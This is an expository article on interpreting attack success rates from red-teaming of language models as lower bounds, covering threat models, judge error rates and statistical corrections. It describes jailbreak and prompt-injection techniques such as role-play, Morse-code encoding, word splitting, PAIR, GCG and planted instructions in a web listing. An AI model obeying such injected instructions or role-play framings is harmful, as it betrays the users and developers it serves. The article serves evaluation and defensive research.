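# Reading Attack Success Rates as Lower Bounds on Vulnerability

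## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested goals on which an attack against an AI system succeeded. A goal is an unwanted behaviour, such as answering one harmful request or sending one email nobody asked for. ASRs come from red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Red teams traditionally collected examples of failure, and many still do only that. But developers and researchers increasingly report ASRs and use them to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new attack is more effective than older ones.

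People often call a measured attack success rate a lower bound on a system's vulnerability, because no evaluator can try every attack and someone more skilled or more patient would presumably have got further. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) similarly warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses open to actors with more time, resources or luck. That seems right, but a lower bound has to apply to some quantity, and a percentage alone doesn't specify which one.

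### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most of the systems tested are large language models, which generate text in reply to a prompt, or agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or an email account.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get around restrictions on the model's output. In a harmless example, a bank uses a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) to restrict its chatbot to discussing banking. The chatbot refuses when a customer asks for a limerick about cats. The customer then asks it to play a bank clerk who calms nervous clients with cat limericks, and it writes one. NIST lists this kind of role-play as a manual technique, along with disguising a request in an encoding such as Morse code.

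In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a person who asks an AI to research apartments that meet certain criteria. Whoever wrote one of the listings has planted text in it telling the AI to pick that listing whatever the user wants. The user ends up with a worse apartment despite having typed nothing unusual. The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and nothing firmly marks which is which.

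*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat the model designer's intent, from prompt injections, which defeat the user's. NIST divides prompt injections into "direct" ones, carried out by the user, and "indirect" ones, carried out by a third party. OpenAI uses "prompt injection" only for third-party attacks, which is the more convenient convention.

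### One measurement from start to finish

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreak attacks against three small models with downloadable weights. One combination, the PAIR attack against Llama 2-7B, is enough to show every step.

The evaluators first chose 50 harmful requests as goals, using a version of the public collection AdvBench without near-duplicates. One request is for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer.

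Nguyen and colleagues then generated attacks with PAIR, which uses a second language model to reword the request and reword it again based on the target's answer. They allowed three parallel streams of up to three rounds each, so the target could generate up to nine responses per goal.

They then ran the target, Llama 2-7B, at a temperature of 0.8 (temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word) and fixed several other sampling parameters. The model's name alone doesn't fully describe what they attacked, because the model's output also depends on these settings. The target system includes the model, its system prompt, settings, tools and safeguards, and changing any of these can change the attack success rate.

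Scoring came fourth. The judge, meaning whatever person, rule or model decides whether an attempt succeeded, was in this case another language model, Qwen3-30B, following the written instructions of a scoring method called StrongREJECT. In the published method, a refusal scores zero. Any other answer gets a mark from 1 to 5 for specificity, *s*, and another for convincingness, *c*, which combine into

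$$z = \frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

The study counted a response as a success if its score exceeded 0.5. An answer with marks of 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and passes, while one with two 3s scores exactly 0.5 and fails. A judge of this type compares the response with the original request and ignores the attacker's rewritten prompt. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, explains that the rewriting may have changed the prompt's wording so much that its intent is no longer recognisable.

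Last came aggregation. For each goal the judge kept the highest-scoring of the candidate responses, and 4 of the 50 goals passed. The ASR of PAIR on this target was therefore 8%. (A cruder judge, which only checked for stock refusal phrases, put the same combination at 88%.)

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes automated vulnerability scanners as following much the same sequence, except for the last step. There, the ASR is the share of attack *attempts* that succeed, whereas Nguyen and colleagues count goals. The two conventions can give very different rates. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts on each of 100 goals, and 12 of the goals are achieved exactly once. The ASR is 12% if the evaluator counts goals, but 1.2% (12 in 1,000) if the evaluator counts attempts.

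### The estimate and the estimand

Of the two conventions, jailbreak research usually counts goals, which makes "attack success rate" a poor name. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, points out that the name suggests a fraction of attacks, whereas the published figures are fractions of attack goals that somebody achieved. Counting goals is sensible because an attacker who wants one phishing page needs only one success, and the failed attempts before it took only time and money. But researchers then have to decide how to combine the results of many attempts into a verdict on one goal, and a more generous rule gives a higher rate even when the target and the prompts stay the same.

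The same paper provides a framework for saying what an ASR is a bound on, using the statistical distinction between an estimate and its estimand, the true quantity being estimated. If 65% of treated patients in a clinical trial are alive after three years, that figure is an estimate. The estimand is the survival rate in the wider population of patients, which doctors want to know but nobody has observed. An ASR is likewise an estimate, and its estimand is a probability of success. To specify which probability, the evaluator has to state a threat model, which Chouldechova and colleagues divide into three parts.

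The success criteria define which responses count as the unwanted behaviour. They are an ideal standard, such as an expert's ruling after checking a response against the company's policy. The judge in the experiment only approximates that standard and makes mistakes. Precision isn't enough here either. Defining undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" would be perfectly clear, but a rate based on that definition would have no bearing on safety.

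The goal distribution is the population of goals that the tested ones represent. Evaluators probably leave this part vague most often. A random sample of the harmful requests that real users send to a deployed system would represent a clear population, but benchmark designers often choose goals by rather arbitrary rules of thumb, which makes it hard to say what the success rate generalises to.

The conditions are the attacker's constraints, resources, and information, and whether the attacker may build the attack on the target itself or has to build it on another model and rely on it transferring to the target.

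With those three parts fixed, along with the target system and the rule for combining attempts, the estimand for an attack *a* is

$$p(a) = \Pr_{g \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\text{attack } a \text{ achieves goal } g \text{ by the success criteria}\big],$$

where the goal *g* is a random draw from the goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In words, p(a) is the true probability that attack *a* succeeds on a goal from the stated population. Chouldechova and colleagues call it the attack success probability.

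Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists what an observed rate depends on: the model, the procedure for eliciting the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same, so p(a) is not a property of the model alone, as its number of parameters is.

### What the attacker may know and do

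Two of the conditions come up so often that they have their own vocabulary.

Attacks differ in whether they respond to the target. An evaluator fixes a static attack before the test and does not change it in response to what the target does. The built-in attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, are static templates. An adaptive attack is designed or revised against the particular target and its defences, but definitions differ on how much revision this takes. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) applies the word to any outside procedure that observes the results of attacking the defended system and then rewrites its injection. Nasr and colleagues also require the attacker to change strategy to counter the defence's design and to devote considerable resources to doing so, which excludes a stock search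 algorithm run without modification. PAIR, as Nguyen and colleagues ran it, is adaptive in the weaker sense because it rewords its prompts in response to the target's answers.

The other condition is the attacker's access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and can compute how a small change to the input would change the output. An attacker at the middle level sends prompts and sees the scores that the model assigns to possible next words. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text, roughly like someone typing into a public chatbot. An attacker at each level can do everything that an attacker at a lower level can. NIST treats control over documents and web pages as a separate capability, and indirect prompt injection depends on it. The apartment attacker needs to be able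 to edit a listing but doesn't need access to the model.

A reported attack success rate should also include the number of attempts. ASR@k is the share of goals achieved at least once within *k* attempts, so ASR@1 allows one attempt per goal, and the rate cannot fall as *k* grows. Recent papers such as *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated prompt-injection attack, plot ASR@k against *k*. However, the compute used per attempt varies between attacks. On the same hardware, 100 attempts by AutoPI can use less compute than 10 by a rival attack called PIMiner.

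Older labels for these quantities are unreliable. Chouldechova and colleagues use "Top-1" for the case where at least one of several attempts on a goal succeeds, while the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer jailbreak uses it for the success rate of the single best template across all goals.

### Twelve goals out of a hundred

In a hypothetical study, an evaluator draws 100 goals from a stated collection and puts each one into the same role-play template. The evaluator sends each prompt once to a target system whose configuration doesn't change, and reads only the text it returns. The judge scores 12 of the 100 responses as successes.

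A test set of 100 goals is realistic. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested its attacks on 100 of the 400 goals in HarmBench, a standard collection, and kept the collection's seven categories of harm in proportion.

The template is one attack pattern, *a*, meaning one method of producing attacks. It is static and needs only text access. With one attempt per goal, the share of goals achieved equals the share of attempts that succeed. The measured ASR@1 is 12%, which is an estimate of p(a), the chance that this template would succeed on a new goal from the same collection.

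People who ask how vulnerable a system is seldom have one template in mind. They want to know how well an attacker could do with a better choice. For a stated set of attacks A, the worst case is the highest success probability that any attack in the set reaches:

$$V(A) = \max_{a \in A} \, p(a).$$

V(A) depends heavily on which attacks A includes, as the experiments of Maple and colleagues show. They ran PAIR against Mistral-7B with each of the three system prompts that PAIR's inventors released for the attacking model, allowing three rounds of rewording. The measured success rates were 53%, 55% and 69%. If A consists of these three versions, the natural estimate of V(A) is 69%. But the versions succeeded on partly different goals, and for 88% of the goals, at least one version succeeded. An attacker can try all three in turn and keep whatever works. This combined procedure is also an attack,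 and including it in A raises the worst-case estimate to 88% without any new prompts. It uses more attempts, however, so the conditions have to permit them.

In the study with 12 successes, the attack success rate is 12% of these 100 goals, with this template, one attempt per goal, this configuration and this judge. That 12% might serve as a lower bound on p(a), which concerns a single template, or on V(A), in which case someone has to specify which attacks belong to A.

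## Why one successful attack sets a floor, and for which quantity

Once someone has settled which attacks belong to A, the lower bound takes one line to prove. V(A) is a maximum over the attacks in A, and none of them can exceed it. So for every attack *a* in A,

$$p(a) \le V(A).$$

If the role-play template really does succeed on 12% of goals, the worst case is at least 12% for every set of attacks that includes the template. The other attacks in the set make no difference to this, and nobody needs to have tried them. (An infinite set may have no single highest value, only one that its attacks approach ever more closely. The inequality survives.)

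V(A) also cannot fall when A grows. If B contains every attack in A and some others besides, the maximum over B has more candidates:

$$A \subseteq B \quad\Rightarrow\quad V(A) \le V(B).$$

More attempts, better access and more knowledge all enlarge the set in this way, because the attacker can choose not to use them. For example, an attacker with ten attempts can stop after one.

A floor measured for a weaker attacker therefore also holds for a stronger one. If a template that needs only text access succeeds 12% of the time, 12% is also a floor for an attacker who has the weights as well. The reverse doesn't hold. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives the example of GCG, an attack that searches for a string to append to a request and needs the weights to compute its gradients. A rate measured with GCG isn't by itself a floor for attackers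 who see only a chatbot's replies. It becomes one if the threat model lets them obtain the finished string, for example from a blog post.

### What the bound assumes

With a proof this short, anyone who doubts a particular floor should look at its assumptions.

The inequality applies to the true p(a), but evaluators only have a measured rate. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the rate a judge reports can differ from the rate according to reference labels, which are verdicts reached independently of that judge. Their two judges measured PAIR's success rate against Llama 2-7B at 8% and 88%. If the true rate is 8%, that experiment gives no reason to think the worst case is near 88%. Measurement error is a large subject, and the bound is easier to understand if p(a) is known exactly.

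The target must also stay the same. Suppose the developer responds to the 12% result by adding a filter that recognises the template. The old floor still holds for the old configuration, but the new configuration might refuse every prompt built on the template. The only way to find out is to run the attack again.

The success rate also depends on which goals are tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) discusses an AI that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. An evaluator can predict a similar score on further questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from it. Likewise, a template that succeeds on 12% of one collection of harmful requests might succeed on 2% or 40% of the requests that real attackers care about.

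Finally, the attacker must be able to mount *a*. Maloyan lists limits on queries, computation and time alongside the attacker's access. An attack that needs 10,000 queries per goal doesn't belong to A if the service closes suspicious accounts after 100 queries.

Evaluators sometimes have advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train the model further on harmful examples. Barnett and Thiergart favour such advantages because they make it harder to miss a dangerous capability. But a success that depends on them sets a floor on vulnerability only for attackers who have them too. If someone steals the weights, the thief can suddenly mount attacks that only the evaluators could mount before.

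### Four meanings of "how vulnerable"

Even when all of this holds, p(a) is a floor for only some of the things people mean by vulnerability. Maloyan defines four relevant quantities, which are easiest to follow for a deterministic target, one that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. For such a target, let *s*(*a*, *g*) be 1 if attack *a* achieves goal *g* and 0 if it doesn't. Then p(a) is the average of *s*(*a*, *g*) over the goals.

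The worst case V(A) is the success rate of the best single attack. It describes an attacker who has to choose one method and use it for everything:

$$V(A) = \max_{a \in A}\, \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[s(a,g)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_g$ means the average over goals. Maloyan writes this quantity as $V_{\text{worst}}$ and, confusingly, uses a plain $V$ for an average over attacks.

An attacker who can choose a different method for each goal does at least as well. Maloyan calls the resulting rate the vulnerability to a pointwise-optimal adaptive attack:

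$$V_{\text{per goal}}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\max_{a \in A}\, s(a,g)\Big].$$

The only change is that the maximum has moved inside the average. For any one goal, the best available attack does at least as well as *a* does. Averaging over the goals preserves that, and since it is true of every attack in A, it is true of the best single one:

$$p(a) \;\le\; V(A) \;\le\; V_{\text{per goal}}(A).$$

So p(a) is a floor for the best single attack and for the best choice of attack for each goal.

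It is not a floor for the average over a population of attackers. If a share *w*(*a*) of them uses attack *a*, that average is

$$\bar{V} = \sum_{a \in A} w(a)\, p(a),$$

and a single attack can easily do better than the average.

The success probability p(a) is also not a floor for the expected harm from attack *a*, which Maloyan defines as p(a) multiplied by the attack's severity, the damage to expect if it works. When severity is measured from 0 to 1, p(a) is a ceiling on expected harm, because multiplying by severity can't increase it.

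### Three attacks on four goals

Suppose an evaluator tries three attacks on four goals against a deterministic target. Two are the role-play and Morse code techniques described earlier. The third is word splitting, which Maloyan describes as breaking up forbidden words with special characters so that a filter doesn't recognise the fragments.

| Attack | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Success rate |
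|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | achieved | achieved | failed | failed | 50% |
| Morse code | failed | achieved | achieved | failed | 50% |
| Word splitting | failed | failed | failed | achieved | 25% |
| Best choice for each goal | achieved | achieved | achieved | achieved | 100% |

Role-play and Morse code tie for the best single attack, each achieving 50% of the goals. Choosing the right attack for each goal achieves 100%. If a third of attackers use each method, the average is 42%.

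An evaluator who had run only word splitting would have reported 25%. That is a correct floor for the success rate of the best single attack, which is 50%, and for the rate when the best attack is chosen for each goal, which is 100%. The 50% from role-play is also a valid floor for both quantities. It is not a floor for the average attacker's success rate, which is 42% if the three attacks are used equally often. If 80% of attackers used word splitting and 10% used each of the others, the average would fall to 30%.

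The average can also fall when a new attack succeeds where the others failed. With role-play and Morse code alone, the average is 50%. Adding word splitting lowers it to 42%, even though word splitting succeeds on the one goal that the other two attacks couldn't reach and raises the success rate from choosing the best attack for each goal from 75% to 100%. A developer who reports the mean over a suite of attacks can therefore make a system look safer by adding weak attacks. Pooled rates have the same problem because they are averages. Maloyan shows that if evaluators draw pairs of inputs and attacks at random, the measured ASR converges on the average for that family of attacks as the sample grows. The true average over attacks in A is still a valid floor for V(A), since an average can't exceed a maximum, but it is a lower floor than the best attack in the suite would give.

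Expected harm can reverse the ranking. Suppose goals 1 to 3 are limericks that a banking chatbot shouldn't write, with a severity of 0.01, and goal 4 is a transfer out of a customer's account, with a severity of 1. The expected harm from role-play is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Word splitting has half the success rate, but its expected harm is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

Is the 100% realistic? The attacker either has to know in advance which method suits which goal or has to try them in turn, which takes up to three attempts per goal. If the threat model allows three attempts, V(A) is 100% as well, because trying all three counts as an attack in A, as with the PAIR variants earlier. If it allows one attempt and gives the attacker no way of telling which method will work, 50% is the relevant figure. The distance between the two is really a matter of what the attacker may do. (On a target with some randomness,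 trying several attacks can beat even the best single choice for each goal, because another attack may succeed where the best one happened to fail.)

Maple and colleagues propose reporting several of these numbers together. Alongside the best and mean ASR over the variants of an attack, they define union coverage, the share of goals that at least one variant achieved. They also define a variant sensitivity measure,

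$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}},$$

which is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Their three PAIR variants had a mean ASR of 59% against a best of 69%, so the VSM works out at about 0.14. The VSM in the three-attack example is similar, about 0.17. But union coverage exceeds the best ASR by 19 percentage points for the PAIR variants and by 50 points in the example. A small difference between the best and the average attack evidently doesn't guarantee that the attacks work on the same goals.

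Maple and colleagues recommend that defenders use union coverage to decide what to patch first. This seems sensible, because removing word splitting leaves the best single rate in the table at 50%, so a defender who looked only at that rate would have no reason to fix it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much such rates can differ for one model. The developer tested the model with Shade, an automated search for attacks, and reported both the fraction of attempts that drew out a harmful response and the fraction of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In cyber attacks, influence operations, general harmful content and indirect prompt injection, few attempts worked, but Shade found a working attack in most scenarios. For biological and chemical weapons, it found one in fewer than half. The rate per attempt is low partly because Shade deliberately explores many unproductive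 paths. Someone choosing a model on that rate alone could think that most scenarios were safe from a patient attacker.

### Finding an attack and failing to find one

A failed attack doesn't lower the floor set by a successful one. If p(a) is zero, the inequality becomes V(A) ≥ 0, which is always true. The worst case may be an attack that nobody has run.

Software testers have long faced this problem. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a university computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, which could receive 2⁵⁴ pairs of numbers. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, but trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers could therefore check only a negligible fraction of the pairs, and whole classes of critical multiplications might go untested. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence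 of bugs, "but never to show ...".

Language models have far more possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive 10²⁰ different prompts of just four tokens, more than five thousand times the number of multiplications in Dijkstra's example. Real prompts can be thousands of tokens long.

Dijkstra's argument applies as long as the tester treats the mechanism as a black box and merely compares inputs with outputs. People who quote the slogan often omit this condition. Dijkstra's remedy was to write programs whose structure allows them to be proved correct. An attack success rate is a black-box result in this sense, even when the attacker used the weights to find the prompt. Failed attacks give some information about the worst case, but bounding it from above requires further assumptions.

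Multipliers and AI systems also differ in what counts as failure. A single wrong product shows that a multiplier is faulty, because its specification allows no errors, whereas claims about AI systems usually concern rates. If an attack on a deterministic target succeeds on one of 100 goals, it refutes the claim that no attack works and sets the floor at 1% of those goals. Setting the floor at 12% would require successes on 12 of them.

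*Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) applies this reasoning to red teaming with an imaginary cooking assistant. A tester tries prompts on two practice questions, how to get french fries out of a deep fryer and how to get a cake out of the oven. Normally the assistant recommends a utensil for the fries and gloves for the cake. When the tester adds to the prompt that there are no utensils, the assistant suggests using fingers for the fries. One of the two answers is now unsafe, which gives a score of 0.5. When the tester rules out gloves as well, the assistant recommends bare hands for the cake too, and the score rises to 1.0 even though the assistant hasn't changed. The 0.5 was a correct floor for these two questions, but a slightly more inventive tester could raise it. Gal holds out other questions for the final test and expects the score on those to rise too.

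Gal calls the bounded quantity the "true risk", the worst harm a malicious user could cause. Since the example measures it as a share of questions, it corresponds to V(A), where A includes every prompt anyone might write, and not to Maloyan's product of probability and severity. Trying harder can't lower the best result so far, but it may well leave that result unchanged, so Gal's claim that trying harder would make the number go up is too strong. Still, an attacker can always put more effort into improving a prompt, so the tester can never know that the search is complete.

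The search can make a large difference. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from capability testing, where the evaluator wants the model to succeed and any success is a lower bound on what it can do. In the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The original 5% was a valid lower bound, but it was far below what the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, so a reader could not have known from the original result how far off it was.

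### What a floor is good for

A decision-maker might reasonably object that a lower bound isn't informative enough. If V(A) is at least 12%, it could still be anywhere from 12% to 100%, and no number of failed attacks will lower that floor.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, develops this worry for computer security in general. People can observe that a system is insecure by watching someone break into it, but they can't observe that it is secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet. So nobody can disprove a claim that a system is insecure, which Herley regards as a defect in such claims. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years don't contradict the prediction that a thief will eventually guess it, because the prediction has no deadline.

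The practical damage, Herley argues, is that safeguards pile up. A newly discovered attack can justify adding one, but no possible observation can justify removing one, and defenders have no systematic way to decide which ones matter most. Red teaming can have the same problem. An evaluator who answers every good result by saying a better attacker might have got further will never be wrong, but won't help anyone decide whether a system needs another month of work.

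The objection is strong against the vague claim that a system is more vulnerable than the tests showed, but weaker against the floor itself. The claim "This template achieves 12% of these goals against this configuration" can fail, because another team can repeat the test and get 3%. Herley's partial remedy is to state firmly the conditions under which a claim should make an observable difference. "A sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition for anyone to show that it had been met. A list of permitted attacks with a limit on attempts is much better.

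A floor can settle a decision even if it is far below the worst case. Herley notes that a successful attack can refute the claim that a protection is *sufficient*. Suppose a developer claims that no attacker with text access and ten attempts per goal can achieve more than 5% of a stated set of goals, so that V(A) ≤ 5%. If an attack within those limits has a true success probability of 12%, the claim is false, whether V(A) is 12% or 90%. More testing can't make it true, because adding attacks that fail doesn't lower V(A). The developer has to change the system, claim protection against a weaker attacker, or accept a higher limit.

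This reply seems right, but it settles the question only when the floor is above the limit. Had the limit been 20%, a floor of 12% would have left the question open, as would the low rates that developers most like to publish. Barnett and Thiergart call lower bounds "useful but not sufficient" as guidance for safety requirements. Protective measures must cope with at least what the tests demonstrated, but nobody knows how much more they need to handle. Evaluators can argue from a low floor to a low risk of misuse only if they are better at finding attacks than the attackers are. Barnett and Thiergart think that is likely against amateurs and doubtful against a nation state.

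## When the measured rate is too high to be a floor

The inequality p(a) ≤ V(A) holds for an attack's true success probability, but a measured rate can be higher than the true probability. It may also be higher than the worst case, V(A), and then it isn't a floor.

Errors that lower the measured rate are much less serious. If a judge misses half of the successes, the evaluator reports 6% instead of 12%, and 6% is still a valid floor. So the errors to look for are those that raise the rate. The judge can count failures as successes, the sampled goals can happen to be easy, and the evaluator can pick the best of many attacks after seeing the results.

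### The judge's two error rates

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of genuine successes that the judge scores as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it scores as successes. With one attempt per goal, a goal can enter the count in two ways: either the attack worked and the judge scored it correctly, or the attack failed and the judge got it wrong. Writing p for p(a), the expected rate is therefore

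$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how judge errors distort comparisons between systems, but it matters just as much for floors.

Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successes and counts 5% of failures as successes. Against a weak system, where p is 50%, the expected measured rate is 47.5%, which is slightly too low. Against a strong system, where p is 2%, it is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. The judge overestimates the second rate because 98% of attempts against the strong system fail, compared with 50% against the weak one, so there are more failures to miscount and few successes to miss.

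Comparing the formula with p shows that the measured rate is a floor in expectation only if

$$\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p) \;\le\; (1-\text{TPR})\cdot p.$$

The left side is the share of goals that the judge wrongly counts, and the right side is the share that it misses. On average, then, the rate is a floor if the judge misses at least as many successes as it wrongly adds. Solving for p gives a threshold:

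$$p \;\ge\; \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold for judges that grade ordinary answers as correct or incorrect. In its example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so the raw score is too high whenever the true score is below 75%. For the judge in the previous paragraph, the threshold is one third, and most attacks on a well-defended system will have a true success rate below that.

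A floor is still available for every p. Since the TPR can't exceed 1, the expected rate is at most p + FPR·(1 − p), and rearranging gives

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] - \text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}}.$$

If the expected rate is 12% and the FPR is 5%, p is at least 7.4%. The evaluator doesn't need to know the TPR to get this bound, and can safely overestimate the FPR, because a higher FPR only lowers the bound. At an FPR of 12% the bound is zero, since such a judge would report 12% for an attack that never works.

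### Correcting the rate, or reading the successes

An evaluator who knows both error rates can go further and estimate p itself. Solving the first formula for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

$$p = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

With a TPR of 90%, the correction lowers the 12% to 8.2%. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, along with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the two error rates as well as in the test. Evaluators estimate the error rates from a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

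The correction works badly if the judge can barely tell success from failure, because the denominator, TPR minus FPR, is then close to zero. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured this difference for one judge on biology questions and found 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11, and using the judge's error rates on the first model to correct the second model's result would introduce a different distortion. A small calibration set is also a problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. It estimated the judge's false positive rate for one catalogue from three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

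The formula for the floor is more stable, since 1 − FPR is close to 1 for any usable judge. It still requires an FPR measured on responses like those in the test.

There is also a way to do without the FPR, which is to read the responses that the judge passed. The share of them that are genuine successes is the judge's precision. If the attack really worked on a goal that the judge passed, that goal counts towards p whatever the judge did elsewhere, and any successes it missed only add to p. So, with one attempt per goal,

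$$p \;\ge\; \text{precision} \times \mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}].$$

In the study with 12 successes out of 100, this means reading 12 responses. If a reader confirms eight of them, the confirmed rate is 8%. Estimating the FPR would instead require labelling many failures. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) suggests that anyone presenting a new attack or defence should check about 100 outputs by hand, but notes that human judges also produce false positives.

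### How far judges disagree

Besides Qwen3-30B and the search for refusal phrases, Nguyen and colleagues used a classifier as a third judge. Its developers had trained it on human preferences between pairs of answers. Some of the success rates are below.

| Attack and target | Refusal-phrase search | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception, Llama 2 | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| PAIR, Llama 2 | 88% | 60% | 8% |
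| Persuasive prompts, Vicuna | 92% | 18% | 100% |
| Translation into rarer languages, mean of three models | 96% | 63% | 3% |

DeepInception wraps a request in a science-fiction story with several nested layers. It produced only one response per goal, so the spread from 0% to 48% can't come from the judges scoring different responses. The other three attacks produced several responses per goal, and a separate model chose which one the classifier scored. Part of the spread in those rows may come from that choice.

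Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. Two judges may define success differently, or may share a definition and make different mistakes. For the translation attack, reading the responses helped. Of the 50 Vicuna responses they reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but provides no help. The phrase search isn't always the most lenient judge, though. For persuasive prompts against Vicuna, it passed 46 goals, while Qwen3-30B passed all 50.

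A cautious evaluator might report the lowest of the three rates. It is a floor as long as at least one judge doesn't overstate the success rate, because it can't exceed that judge's rate. For DeepInception the lowest rate is 0%, which is uninformative because no success rate can be below 0%.

Erez and colleagues found similar disagreement in Garak, a widely used open-source vulnerability scanner. They took three models' responses to 25 categories of attack and compared the verdicts of Garak's detectors with those of a language-model judge. Most of the detectors match text against fixed rules. The detectors and the judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in the worst category.

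Erez and colleagues then had a third model score the 22 unstable categories again as a reference. Garak's detectors agreed with it 72% of the time and the language-model judge 89%, though the detectors did better in four categories. They put the resulting uncertainty in success rates at up to 33 percentage points either way. This is a worst case, because they obtained each interval by adding and subtracting the share of responses on which judge and reference disagreed, and disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel. The reference also overcounted successes on 200 responses that one of the researchers had labelled. It wrongly counted 10 and missed 4, so a rate based on it would have been three points too high.

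Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found gaps of up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular models. These studies mostly compare one automated judge with another. To tell whether a measured rate is a floor, it's more useful to know how often people agree when a judge counts an attack as successful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels for 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had scored as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, as its own counts show.) The labellers weren't especially strict, since they counted an answer as harmful if the model complied, even if the instructions would have failed in practice. The 22% pools several attacks and models in unequal numbers, so nobody should use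 it to correct another study, but it suggests that a judge's precision can be very low.

The worst affected attack was Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and stops when a judge labels one of the answers a success. In one comparison, it had the highest measured success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. More attempts give the attack more chances to succeed, but they also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% FPR, given 50 independent attempts per goal, would count 39.5% of goals as achieved even if no response was harmful. When an attack makes several attempts per goal, the FPR in the formulas above must therefore be the rate for the whole procedure, not for a single response.

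In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four other judges scored a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses and did little better than chance. Every response in the subset had already passed one judge, so it contained no plain refusals, which almost any judge would score correctly. The result therefore shows that judges do badly on doubtful answers but doesn't give their FPR over a full test. Adding judges may not fix the problem, because the four were nearly unanimous on some goals and still wrong.

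### Requests that break no policy

An attack success rate may be too high even when the judge is right that the model complied, because the request may have been harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful prompts that another team had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that providers' policies restrict. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Even when that team sent each prompt once without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the prompts counted as successes, depending on the model, and in some categories the share was above 80%.

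Chouldechova and colleagues then checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have violated the policy for one prompt, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Many of the prompts are questions about whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign posts, with no details of the campaign. Llama 3 reasonably responded to the prompt about campaign posts by requesting more information, and it refused the one clear violation.

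The original study reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If an attack achieves eight of these ten goals, the number of actual violations could range from zero to eight, depending on which eight they are and how one treats the borderline cases.

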